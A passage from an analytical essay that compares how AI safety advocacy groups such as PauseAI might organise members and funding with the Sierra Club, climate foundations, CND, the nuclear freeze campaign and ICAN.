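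Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching institutions, disagrees with both Leicht and PauseAI. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he says most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks policy groups worry too much about respectability when they could simply tell people about them. If he is right, a staff-led campaign with a good briefing team might succeed without any members.

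A campaign could test Alfour's claim against PauseAI's by briefing a few hundred legislators, asking constituents to write to a random half of them, and seeing which half did more. The Brussels conference did not test this, because the politicians who attended had chosen to come.

### Could someone else take over the movement?

Even if PauseAI recruited millions of voters, someone else might end up directing them. A commenter named Tsvi relayed this objection from a group chat whose members seemed hostile to campaigns against AI research. The argument is that the people now building support for a ban are not highly skilled politicians, and that when unskilled people gather a lot of political support, skilled ones tend to take it over and use it for their own purposes.

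The chat's historical example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to protect the public from the railway companies. On this account, the railways came to use it to suppress competition. AI companies might similarly set up a sham self-regulatory body and get it a role in deciding which research is allowed. They could then block their rivals' research and continue their own in the name of safety. The treaty campaigners had sought would then exempt the companies they had wanted to stop.

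Tsvi did not think this likely or harmful enough to outweigh the benefits of campaigning for a ban. Another commenter pointed out that the railways had captured a regulator, not a movement, so the example counts equally against regulation that experts win in private. Tsvi replied that private negotiations have some natural protection that a public movement lacks. But they can also go wrong, and Campos and Schiff's warning about close ties to industry applies most strongly to the people who would negotiate.

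Da Rui replied that PauseAI is not building the shapeless mass the objection describes. She said that members who understand the cause and have real responsibilities would be hard to mislead, and that many already distrust the industry. Fournes added that a movement built around a precise demand is harder to capture, because people can see when someone has changed the demand. PauseAI also relies on the safeguards in its charter.

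These answers address a takeover of PauseAI better than a takeover of the law it wants. PauseAI can expel a chapter that changes its message, but it has no such power over a regulator or a treaty negotiator. Its best protection would be supporters who keep watching after a treaty is signed and know enough to recognise a bad exception. Da Rui cites PauseAI's structure and its leaders' integrity as safeguards within the group, but members who have no vote would have little formal protection if she were wrong about either.

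### What might move the public

Social Change Lab has tested part of Leicht's claim that fear of extinction cannot sustain a mass movement. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. The lab had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

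*Monthly contestation updates*, by The Contentious Politics of AI Network, reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in the lab's research. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that warnings about extinction might do badly because reminders of death make people defensive, so they play down the message or avoid it. PauseAI seems to have noticed the appeal of other subjects. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI's Irina Tavera spoke about autonomous weapons at the London march in February.

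The trial supports Leicht's view that a large movement would have to draw on other concerns, but it measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The tens of thousands who signed up to PauseAI UK in September 2026 were reacting partly to news about extinction. Turnout can be low within the AI safety field too. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* complains that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington, fewer than the number who work in AI safety.

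Some evidence supports Leicht's claim that credible experts would suffer from being linked to protesters. Fournes says scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. This shows that experts fear the association, but not that it has harmed any of them. The CeSIA commenter thought PauseAI had helped in France by publicly challenging prominent sceptics, which would have been difficult for a centre like CeSIA.

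Leicht's alternative also has risks, because people may become angry about AI whether or not AI safety groups organise them. The CeSIA commenter thinks a public movement is unavoidable and would rather it focused on catastrophic risks. Transformer suggests that a violent attack in 2026, which AI safety insiders condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated, may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn fear into political action. One attack is not enough to show that a better-organised movement would have prevented it.

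Part of the dispute is about who ought to decide, which better evidence would not settle. Someone could accept that a mass membership would choose cruder policies and still believe that people whose lives are at risk should have a say. Others might think preventing extinction matters more than who takes part.

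## How the climate movement divides power between members and funders

Climate activism is only partly a mass movement, although Campos and Schiff describe it as one, in contrast to the elite-led project of AI safety. The Sierra Club's members elect its board and can vote on its policies, and protest groups have brought tens of thousands of people to rallies. But foundations and professional lobbyists led the campaign for an American carbon cap, with little public involvement. Climate groups have also had disputes that AI safety groups have so far avoided, including one in which members, leaders and a very large donor all cared about the same policy.

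### The Sierra Club's members and local groups

The Sierra Club, founded in 1892, is one of the best-known environmental groups in the United States. Its members elect all 15 directors and the committees that run its chapters and local groups. Andrews, Ganz and colleagues (2010), in *Leadership, Membership, and Voice*, studied the club in 2003 and 2004, when it had 750,000 members, 62 chapters (roughly one per state) and 343 local groups. About 12,500 volunteers, or one member in sixty, held some kind of leadership post.

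Most members joined in response to direct mail and never met anyone from the local group the club had assigned them to. Their dues supplied 28.6% of the club's revenue in 2002, a larger share than at any other national environmental organisation with comparable figures. Although its members choose its board, the club got most of its money in other ways.

Andrews and colleagues studied why some local groups did better than others. They interviewed 368 chapter and group leaders by telephone and collected written surveys from 1,624 committee members. They compared how much recognition each group got from officials and the press, how many members took part, and how much its leaders learned.

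The typical group had about 1,100 members on paper but only four volunteers who gave five or more hours a week. Groups with more of these volunteers had more participants, and once the researchers took this into account, the number of members on paper made little difference. Groups whose leaders planned together and held each other to account also had more participants. Participation was no higher in groups that received more money from the club's higher levels, but it was higher in groups that raised more money themselves, perhaps because raising it meant holding events and talking to people.

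The study compares groups at one moment, so committed volunteers may have joined groups that were already lively rather than making them lively. Many of the figures are the group leaders' own estimates, and the Sierra Club Foundation paid for part of the research. Still, the results suggest that a rich donor could buy a national advertising campaign more easily than an active local group.

### The vote on immigration

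By 1998 the Sierra Club's policy was to take no position on immigration. Some members objected because they thought immigration increased the American population and therefore environmental damage. The Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club to Remain Neutral on Immigration* describes how they collected more than 1,200 signatures and forced a vote of the whole membership that year. Their supporters included the biologist E.O. Wilson and Gaylord Nelson, the founder of Earth Day.

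The club's leaders opposed the petition by putting a second measure on the ballot that reaffirmed neutrality. The petitioners said this would confuse voters. The club's president also threatened to resign if the petition passed. Neutrality won by 60.1% to 39.2%. Nearly 85,000 members voted, about 15% of the membership and the highest turnout in a decade.

The petitioners' side then tried to win seats on the board. In an interview for the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hostile Takeover*, a former club president named Cox said that Ben Zuckerman, an advocate of tighter immigration controls, lost when he campaigned on the issue but won in 2002 after leaving it out of his ballot statement. In 2004 three well-known outsiders, including former Colorado governor Richard Lamm, stood together. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Sierra Club Voters Defeat Challengers' Board Bids* (2004) reports that outside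 organisations urged their supporters to join the club to vote. Nearly 23% of members voted, a record, and the challengers lost.

A year later members again rejected tighter limits on migration, by 102,455 votes to 19,898. Dick Schneider, a leader of the losing side, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club Members Vote to Stay Neutral in the Immigration Debate* that the club's hierarchy had outspent his group 20 to 1. Such a gap may have affected the margin, but it seems unlikely to have produced a five-to-one majority.

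Leslie King (2008) concludes in *Ideology, Strategy and Conflict in a Social Movement Organization* that the Sierra Club's democratic structure let its factions keep pursuing their own agendas. PauseAI's leaders fear this sort of organised campaign by people with another cause. The threat to the Sierra Club was real, but members who normally ignored elections voted in response and defeated the campaign.

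### David Gelbaum's condition

During the 2004 contest, Lamm and another candidate demanded to know who had given the Sierra Club Foundation more than $100 million. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Candidates Fault Sierra Club Finances* (2004) reports that most directors did not know, and neither did the club's president, who was supposed to be told. The executive director, Carl Pope, denied that the anonymous donors were pressing the club to oppose the candidates, saying they "haven't said they are happy or unhappy about it".

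Six months after the election, *The Man Behind the Land* (Weiss, 2004) identified the donor as David Gelbaum, a mathematician who had made a fortune in hedge funds. Gelbaum had given the foundation $101.5 million in two gifts. He said he had played no part in the election, but recalled warning Pope in 1994 or 1995 that the club would "never get a dollar from me" if it opposed immigration.

Gelbaum's warning to the club's most senior employee was a clear threat about a particular policy, and it came three or four years before the 1998 vote. *A Brief Chronology of the Sierra Club's Retreat from the Immigration-Population Connection*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, treats the warning as an important part of the story. Pope's denial does not quite contradict Gelbaum, since Pope was talking about the debate in 2004 and the warning was about ten years old.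 But the denial would have misled readers about what Gelbaum thought.

The members did not know about Gelbaum's warning in 1998 or in the spring of 2004, so they can't have voted to protect his gifts. At most, he could have influenced them through the leaders who did know and who campaigned for neutrality. Those leaders also had other reasons to do so, because they were trying to recruit people from ethnic minorities and thought the petition would make that impossible. Gelbaum was not yet the club's largest donor when he gave his warning, and the two huge gifts came only after the 1998 vote.

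Gelbaum cut back his giving in December 2009. According to Future of Capitalism's *A Left-Wing High Dollar Donor* (2009), he did so because he had invested in clean energy and could not easily sell his stakes, a reason unrelated to immigration.

The club never had to choose between a member vote for restriction and Gelbaum's enormous donations, which would have been the most informative test of his power. His influence is easier to see in the club's programmes. His gifts paid for a tenfold expansion of its wilderness trips for young people, and Pope later said many of its environmental justice programmes had been Gelbaum's idea.

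### The club's elections since then

In most years few members use their power. The Sierra Club's *Board of Directors Election 2026* (2026) reports a turnout of 7.53%, or 41,285 valid ballots out of 548,072. The club's nominating committee had chosen all seven candidates for the five seats. The last winner beat the first loser by 939 votes. An organised group of a thousand members could have changed the result, although they would have needed a candidate they preferred.

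Members can still bypass the committee by petition. The Sierra Club's *Board of Directors Election 2022* (2022) records that two petition candidates won seats. In local elections near San Francisco, a slate of pro-housing campaigners lost, but the Mountain View Voice quotes their estimate that turnout was three or four times the usual level.

The elected board can also overrule the executive director, who runs the staff. In August 2025 it voted unanimously to dismiss the director, Ben Jealous. *Sierra Club in turmoil after board fires executive director* (Hussain and Seidman, 2025) describes a tumultuous period of layoffs and clashes with employees before the vote. Member elections have not prevented the club's decline. It has lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, according to a New York Times article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists'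 *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. The article attributes the loss to infighting after the club moved from climate change to a broader agenda. Some of the four million were supporters without a vote, so the number of voting members may have fallen by less.

### Foundations and the carbon cap

The campaign for a national limit on carbon emissions worked very differently. Its origins go back to 1991, when three large foundations set up the Energy Foundation to pool their money and choose which groups to fund. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, explains that this saved grantees from applying to several funders. Critics said it also let a small staff decide what the movement would ask for. One of them, Mark Dowie, alleged that grantees who questioned the foundation's aims were "kept on a short lease" by warnings that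 they might lose their funding. If Dowie was right, the foundation was changing what groups did as well as choosing groups that already agreed with it.

In 2006 the Hewlett Foundation and other funders hired consultants to plan a more ambitious effort. Their 2007 report, *Design to Win*, urged philanthropists to raise their spending on climate and energy from $210 million a year to more than $600 million. The funders then set up ClimateWorks, which passes on other foundations' money, to carry out much of the plan. Between 2008 and 2011 the foundations in this alliance distributed more than $368 million. Over half of it went to 25 organisations, nearly all of them national groups of lawyers, policy analysts and lobbyists. Very few grants paid for grassroots organising.

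The main policy was cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance of big companies and environmental groups, worked out a proposal and took it to Congress. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2009, but the Senate gave up on it in 2010.

Theda Skocpol, who had earlier written about the decline of membership associations, blamed USCAP's strategy for the failure of cap and trade. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) compares the effort with the campaign for health insurance reform, which succeeded at about the same time. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013) reports her view that USCAP concentrated on deals in Congress and expected its business partners to deliver Republican votes. Meanwhile,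 conservative activists were pressing senators to oppose the bill. According to the Nonprofit Quarterly, the health campaign had a coalition that organised from what Skocpol called the "left edge of the possible", while USCAP had no comparable movement behind it.

The journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley reached a similar conclusion in 2013. In Nisbet's summary, they argued that the funders and their grantees believed compromise with industry was the best way to pass a law, and treated the public as "a kind of background chorus".

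Others thought that Skocpol made too much of one defeat. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* agrees with parts of her analysis but argues that the bill would have passed, and everyone would now be praising USCAP's strategy, if the recession had come at another time or the Senate had not needed 60 votes out of 100 to end debate. Skocpol's report rejects the recession and President Obama's leadership as explanations that are too easy. But she mainly compares two bills that differed in much more than the organising behind them.

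Bill McKibben, who co-founded the climate campaign 350.org, raised another objection in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*. He argued that a small carbon price would no longer do enough, so getting a law through Congress was at best half the task. In his view, insiders and critics who discussed only how to win votes were leaving out whether the law would work.

The foundations' control over the big environmental groups can also be exaggerated. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* reports that in 2017 the Natural Resources Defense Council, one of the main recipients of foundation money, got nearly 75% of its revenue from memberships, individual gifts and bequests, and only 16% from foundations. It could have survived without the foundations, but nearly all their money was restricted to particular purposes, so they may have had more influence over its climate campaign than over the organisation as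 a whole.

*The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther, 2018) reports that Justin Guay, a climate officer at the Packard Foundation, agreed with Nisbet's complaint about the neglect of grassroots pressure.

### Where the grants went after 2010

To test whether funders had changed course, Nisbet compiled 2,502 American climate and energy grants, worth $556.7 million in total, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. Twenty organisations received more than half of the money, led by the Sierra Club with $48.9 million. Nisbet gives no single figure for grassroots work, but four of his categories cover mobilising the public.

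| Purpose of mobilisation grants | Amount | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change in general | $23.3m | 4.2% |
| Renewable energy | $15.0m | 2.7% |
| Opposition to fracking | $3.7m | 0.7% |
| Opposition to the fossil fuel industry | $1.5m | 0.3% |
| Total | $43.5m | 7.8% |

Even this overstates what local activists received. About $26 million went to the Nature Conservancy and the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for the major environmental groups. Without those grants, the share falls to about 3%. But some grants in other categories, such as the $16.2 million for fairness towards poor and minority communities, probably supported local organising.

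The foundations gave only $155,000 specifically to oppose the Keystone XL oil pipeline and similar projects, and $1.3 million to campaigns for fossil fuel divestment. Both causes drew many activists, so these funders probably did not create either cause, though other donors may have helped.

350.org and its allies led both campaigns. They combined online tools with face-to-face organising, and got students, academics and churchgoers to press their own institutions to sell fossil fuel shares. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund was the main backer of 350.org among the 19 foundations. The Wallace Global Fund gave $970,000 of the divestment money and also helped to coordinate the divestment movement. Donors therefore do not always channel movements towards moderation.

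Nisbet's records have gaps, including three missing years for ClimateWorks. The Nathan Cummings Foundation supported his research. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities* says the foundation had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. This connection might have influenced his criticism of funders for ignoring nuclear energy, but it does not change the sums he reports.

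### Comparison with AI safety advocacy

Foundations set up ClimateWorks to carry out a plan they had commissioned, whereas PauseAI began with a handful of protesters. AI safety has no equivalent of the Sierra Club, which had spent a century building its membership before its hardest disputes.

Climate funding is less concentrated than AI safety funding. The Herfindahl index for Nisbet's 19 foundations is about 0.09, equivalent to 11 equal funders, while the six main AI safety funders in 2025 were equivalent to fewer than two. But eight of the 19 foundations belonged to the Design to Win alliance, and counting those eight as one funder raises the index to about 0.40, equivalent to two and a half equal funders.

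No AI safety group is known to have held a referendum like the Sierra Club's. The club's experience suggests that a large, settled membership can resist an organised takeover, but a young group with a few hundred voters would be easier to capture.

The gap in local activity is smaller than the membership figures suggest. A typical Sierra Club group depended on about four committed volunteers, which may not be many more than a small PauseAI chapter has. The Sierra Club group also had about a thousand dues-paying members who could vote, and some of them turned up when a dispute mattered to them.

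## How nuclear arms control campaigns were organised and funded

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI than climate change is. Campaigners warned of a sudden catastrophe that could kill most of humanity, and the subject was so technical that scientists had a large advantage in discussing it. Since 1957 campaigners have tried private meetings of scientists, a British organisation with voting members, an American network of local committees and an international coalition of nonprofits. Two very large funders also stopped funding groups they had supported, and what happened next is better evidence of who depended on whom than the groups' rules are.

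### Pugwash and the Council for a Livable World

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed a manifesto urging scientists to meet to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist with a fortune from steel and railways, offered to pay for a meeting at Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two people came in July 1957, including scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. They attended as private individuals, and a small committee of scientists chose the participants for later meetings.

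The idea for the first meeting came from the manifesto, but Eaton's money made it possible. He also paid for several later meetings. Some American scientists feared that his outspoken support for friendship with the Soviet Union would discredit them. The organisers looked for money elsewhere and were able to continue the meetings without him, partly because an occasional conference costs far less than a permanent staff.

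The influence of the Pugwash scientists is hard to trace because they worked in private. Soviet and American participants discussed how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and why missile defences might speed up the arms race, before their governments signed treaties on testing in 1963 and missile defences in 1972. This timing is weak evidence that the talks led to the treaties, since both governments had their own scientific advisers. But some participants advised their governments directly, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista later used Soviet records and interviews to follow their arguments into official discussions. His findings are good evidence that Pugwash carried ideas between the two sides, but weaker evidence that the treaties depended on it.

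Pugwash still exists, and its British branch still has to seek grants. British Pugwash (2026) reports a year of "financial difficulty" for its youth programme, PeaceJam UK, which failed to win some of the grants it applied for and ran slightly reduced courses.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American atomic bomb project and later campaigned for arms control, also wanted scientists to influence elections. In 1962 he founded what became the Council for a Livable World. He asked supporters to give 2% of their income to political causes that the council recommended, and they wrote their cheques directly to the candidates. Supporters could refuse to fund a candidate they disliked, but experts drew up the list. One of the first candidates on it was George McGovern, who won a Senate seat in South Dakota that year by fewer than 600 votes. The council's money may well have made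 the difference in such a close race, though many other factors may have too.

### How CND acquired voting members

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in November 1957 as a committee of eminent people in London, with Bertrand Russell as president and the clergyman John Collins as chairman. The committee hoped to persuade the Labour Party to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A small pacifist group, the Direct Action Committee, organised the first march between London and the weapons research centre at Aldermaston at Easter 1958, and CND hesitated before supporting it. CND then took over the march, which drew 60,000 people in 1959 and 150,000 in 1961.

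These marchers had no say in how CND was run until it formed a national council in 1961, and it had no formal membership until 1966. Many of them saw CND as a mass movement, while the founders still thought of it as a campaign by well-known people. Russell left to organise illegal sit-down protests, and Collins resigned in 1964, increasingly at odds with his supporters. Edward Walker and colleagues found that American groups without members hardly ever acquire them, but CND did. Its network of local branches, which existed before it had voting members, gave supporters a way to press for more influence.

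CND's annual conference now decides its policy. Each individual has one vote and each organisation has up to five, according to the conference booklet for delegates (CND, 2025). A local group gets one vote for every five voting members, up to that limit. To vote, individuals must pay their subscription and agree to be liable for £1 if CND closes. Delegates elect the chair, three vice-chairs, the treasurer, the company secretary and fifteen members of the council, which oversees the staff.

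The council may take practical considerations, especially money, into account when it carries out the conference's decisions. This gives the leadership some room to delay an expensive idea, but members can at least put their ideas to a vote. In 2025 the local group in Haringey, north London, proposed a demonstration that would go from the Russian embassy to the American one, to emphasise that CND opposes all nuclear weapons. A PauseAI volunteer could suggest something similar, but PauseAI's executives would decide whether to do it.

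Members don't always have much choice in CND's elections. In 2025 there were as many candidates as places for every officer post, so delegates could only endorse or reject them. Seventeen people stood for the fifteen council places, but two were also unopposed candidates for vice-chair. If they took those posts, there was no contest for the council either. Members may have been satisfied with their leaders, or too few people may have wanted the work. The general secretary, the most senior member of staff, is appointed. Sophie Bolt, who took that job in November 2024, had been an elected vice-chair until the month before, so volunteering can lead to a staff job in CND, as it did for Maxime Fournes in PauseAI.

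CND has also taken up causes far from its original one. It helps to organise national demonstrations about Gaza, and a resolution for its 2025 conference called on it to oppose the political party Reform UK. Da Rui and Fournes might see this as the sort of drift that members' votes can cause. But a serving vice-chair, Tony Staunton, proposed the Reform UK resolution, so newcomers were not forcing it on unwilling leaders.

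### CND's membership and money

CND had 4,287 national members in 1979. NATO then decided to put American cruise missiles in Britain and other European countries, and people formed local groups to oppose them. CND revived after these groups appeared and had 50,000 members by 1982. Estimates of its peak membership, around 1985, range from nearly 100,000 (from a University of Warwick student poster by Plonka) to 110,000. CND claimed a further 250,000 supporters in local branches. In October 1983, about 300,000 people marched in London against the missiles.

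By 2006 national membership was down to 32,000. Salisbury CND's *Help us grow the campaign against nuclear weapons in 2026* reports that it rose in 2025 but gives no number. According to CND's accounts, members and other regular givers paid £333,424 in 2024. CND's *Become a member* lists an annual fee of £36 for people in work and £14 for students and people on low incomes. CND would have had about 9,300 members if everyone paid only the higher fee, and about 23,800 if everyone paid only the lower one. Some households share a subscription and some people give extra, so the true figure could fall outside this range, but it is almost certainly far below the peak.

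CND's *Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2025) shows how its income changed between 2023 and 2024.

| Source of income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and regular giving | £337,346 | £333,424 |
| Appeals, grants, donations and other fundraising | £171,812 | £153,533 |
| Legacies | £120,542 | £531,117 |
| Interest and other income | £9,269 | £13,781 |
| Total | £638,969 | £1,031,855 |

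CND's money comes almost entirely from members and supporters, as it also explains on its website, and it refuses money from any agency of a nuclear-armed state. But more than half of the 2024 total came from legacies. Without them, CND would have spent £200,000 more than it received that year, and about £178,000 more in 2023. Donors who have died cannot threaten to withdraw their money over a policy, so legacies make CND more independent of living donors. They also let it keep spending more than its current members pay for.

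CND's opponents used to make a charge much like David Sacks's against AI safety groups. In the 1980s Lord Chalfont, a former disarmament minister, claimed that the Soviet Union was giving European peace groups £100 million a year. Bruce Kent, then CND's general secretary, replied that none of it was reaching "our grotty little office in Finsbury Park". One of CND's fiercest critics, the Coalition for Peace through Security, called itself a grassroots movement but had no members and would not name its funders. Communists were active in CND, but Cathy Massiter, who monitored it for MI5 from 1981 to 1983, found no evidence that the far left controlled it.

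CND had its clearest successes inside the Labour Party. The party conference voted for unilateral nuclear disarmament in 1960 against the wishes of the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, who got the decision reversed a year later. Labour adopted the policy again in 1982 and abandoned it in 1989 after losing two elections. CND members and sympathetic trade unionists helped get the policy adopted both times by arguing and voting for it within the party. But public support for unilateral disarmament stayed at about one person in four, and Britain kept its nuclear weapons.

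### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Outrider's *Nuclear Freeze Movement* explains that she chose a moderate demand to unite the quarrelling parts of the peace movement and appeal to middle-class Americans. Neither country would have to disarm alone, and the freeze would be only a first step towards reductions.

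Local activists soon put the idea to voters. A timeline by Concentric Media records that voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze proposal in November 1980. The national campaign held its first conference the following March, at Georgetown University in Washington. The conferences became annual, and representatives of local groups used them to debate and set the campaign's strategy. A national committee met between conferences. A small office, called the clearinghouse, collected news and materials from local groups and passed them on to others.

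The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, published by the Arms Control Association, that the freeze campaign's organisers turned down East Coast peace groups' offers to host them and put their headquarters in St. Louis, Missouri. They wanted people in the middle of the country to see the campaign as theirs. Much of the work was taking a freeze resolution to any body that would vote on it. Activists began with groups they already belonged to, then approached town meetings, city councils and state legislatures.

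Local committees ran much of the nuclear freeze campaign. TriCollege Libraries' *Freeze Campaigns (State and Local) Collected Records* lists separate organisations for Alabama, South Jersey and Rockland County in New York, and two for Massachusetts. In the autumn of 1982 the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, and voters approved it in nine. No other campaign discussed here gave so many people a direct vote on its main demand, although they did not vote on who should lead the campaign.

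Between 700,000 and a million people gathered in New York on 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament. An extract from the history *The Other Eighties* on the website of its publisher, Macmillan, lists many of the event's sponsors, including religious bodies such as the American Friends Service Committee and Pax Christi USA, and professional ones such as Physicians for Social Responsibility. The freeze campaign did not have to recruit every marcher itself, because churches and professional associations could bring their own members.

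### Foundation money and the freeze

The largest foundation programmes came after the local organising. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, which became two of the main funders of work on nuclear dangers, began their big programmes between 1983 and 1985, after the Massachusetts vote, the New York rally and most of the referendums. Smaller foundations and rich individuals had helped the campaign earlier, but they were supporting an idea that volunteers were already taking to voters. Grants continued long after the campaign's peak. *Wisconsin Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign Education Fund* records that in April 1989 a foundation paid for a network of activists, teachers and journalists in a state that had voted for the freeze almost seven years before.

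It is harder to tell whether grants changed what the campaign did. Forsberg's demand was moderate from the beginning, so the foundations cannot have moderated it. But Carnegie and MacArthur mostly paid for research, fellowships and policy institutes rather than local committees, which resembles the channelling that Jenkins and Eckert found in the civil rights movement. The experts could keep working when public interest faded, unlike many of the volunteers.

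David Meyer's history of the freeze, *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), emphasises politicians more than donors. In his account, the Reagan administration's hostility to arms control pushed established experts and Democrats to ally with protesters. These allies made the campaign more respectable, but those in Washington turned the freeze into something they could support with little political risk. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, then voted later that month to pay for a new nuclear missile, the MX.

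The campaign's records also reflect its move towards conventional politics. According to the State Historical Society of Missouri's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign Records, 1980-1988*, much of the collection concerns efforts to elect sympathetic members of Congress and a sympathetic president. Reagan nevertheless won 49 states in 1984. Three years later the freeze merged with SANE, an older peace organisation with a national office and many members recruited by paid door-to-door canvassers. The merger combined SANE's more dependable income with the freeze's local groups.

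Wittner gives the movement a good deal of credit for the arms reductions that followed, pointing out that it won over most of the public and got the freeze into the Democratic Party's platform. But he has been on the board of Peace Action, the organisation that grew out of the merger, so he has some interest in its reputation. The freeze campaign had shrunk by the time the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, and Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in 1985 is an obvious rival explanation.

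Jeffrey Knopf made a more limited claim in a 1998 book on protest and American arms control policy. He compared several periods and looked for ways protest could have influenced decision-makers. Protesters might make a president fear losing votes, strengthen members of Congress who already wanted talks, or supply ideas that officials could use in arguments with their colleagues. Knopf concluded that the freeze helped push the Reagan administration to open talks on long-range weapons in 1982. This is more convincing than crediting the movement with everything that happened later, because he identifies a particular decision and how the pressure worked. The administration could also concede talks much more easily than a freeze, which it never accepted.

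### ICAN's steering group

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), like the Pro-Human AI Coalition, is made up of organisations. According to its own history, *International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons*, it began in Australia and formally launched in Austria in April 2007. Its founders wanted to repeat the success of the campaign that helped bring about a treaty against landmines. By the end of 2025 it had 731 partner organisations in 113 countries, including CND.

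Under the rules that ICAN (2025) revised in September, a steering group of eight to twelve partner organisations sets policy, oversees the money and supervises the executive director. Any partner may apply to join, but the existing group decides whom to admit, so the partners as a whole do not elect ICAN's leaders. Each organisation in the group has one vote, whatever its size, and must leave for at least two years after serving six years in a row.

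Partners have more freedom over their own work. They can opt out of international actions, pursue other goals and ask the steering group to consider an issue, but they may not undermine ICAN's aims. The steering group can expel a partner that ignores its principles. A large expelled partner with its own members and money could carry on almost unchanged, whereas an expelled PauseAI chapter would lose its name.

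Grants supplied nearly all of ICAN's income of 2.19 million Swiss francs in 2025. In its annual report, ICAN thanks the governments of Austria, Malta and New Zealand, the city and canton of Geneva, several foundations and a list of individuals. It does not give the size of each gift in the report, so its dependence on any one donor is unknown. All three national governments had already joined the treaty that ICAN promotes, which suggests that they support ICAN because they agree with its aims.

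### Norway's withdrawal and the 2017 treaty

ICAN once relied much more heavily on a single donor, Norway. Development Today's *How Norway crippled Nobel laureate ICAN by cutting vital funding* (2017) reports that Norwegian aid had made up almost 90% of ICAN's budget until Norway ended the funding about two years earlier.

Norway's centre-left government hosted the first international conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013, but the conservative coalition that took office later that year changed the policy. It said that it had stopped paying anti-nuclear groups because the grants did not count as foreign aid. Development Today's *Aid cuts targeted process leading to UN ban on nuclear weapons* (2017) records that campaigners did not believe this. The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid connects the cuts with Norway's votes against disarmament resolutions at the United Nations,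 which makes the campaigners' doubts more plausible.

ICAN kept demanding a ban, and 122 governments adopted one at the United Nations on 7 July 2017. Norway, a NATO member, stayed away from the negotiations. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. One of the six tests is whose agenda wins in a disagreement, and this case gives one of the clearest answers. Norway had provided nearly all of ICAN's funding before it turned against the campaign's main demand, but ICAN kept the demand and stayed open. It survived partly because its partners paid their own staff and did much of the campaigning. Losing Norway's money still hurt, and *Development Today* describes Norway as having brought ICAN to its knees.

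ICAN shares credit for the treaty with diplomats from countries such as Austria, Mexico and South Africa, who led the negotiations. Many of their governments had opposed nuclear weapons long before ICAN launched in 2007. ICAN's campaigners lobbied and briefed the diplomats, brought survivors of nuclear explosions to speak to them, and kept pressing for a ban that could go ahead without the nuclear powers. This work makes it plausible that ICAN influenced governments, though nobody can say how many would have voted differently without it.

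At the end of 2025 the treaty had 74 full parties, and another 25 countries had signed it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, and ICAN reports that six of those states enlarged their arsenals that year. The coalition was good at winning support from governments without nuclear weapons, but it has not yet persuaded any government to give up any weapons.

### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

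The MacArthur Foundation was the largest private funder of American groups working on nuclear dangers. It estimated that it supplied about 45% of their philanthropic funding. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its spending at $460 million over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020. The later sum averages roughly $17 million a year.

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear materials one of its "big bets", a time-limited effort to get the world to stop producing material usable in weapons and eliminate existing stockpiles by 2025. The timing was bad, since President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* dates the announcement of the foundation's departure to February 2021. The foundation promised $30 million in final grants over three years.

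The MacArthur Foundation's board had decided that there was "no longer a line of sight" to its target, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The association, itself a grantee, says the board also saw significant evidence of its grantees' impact in many areas of nuclear policy. Groups could therefore do useful work and still lose their funding because the foundation had set a different goal. The grantees had no vote in the foundation's midpoint review. Valerie Chang, who ran the programme, explains in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the foundation reviews every big bet halfway through.

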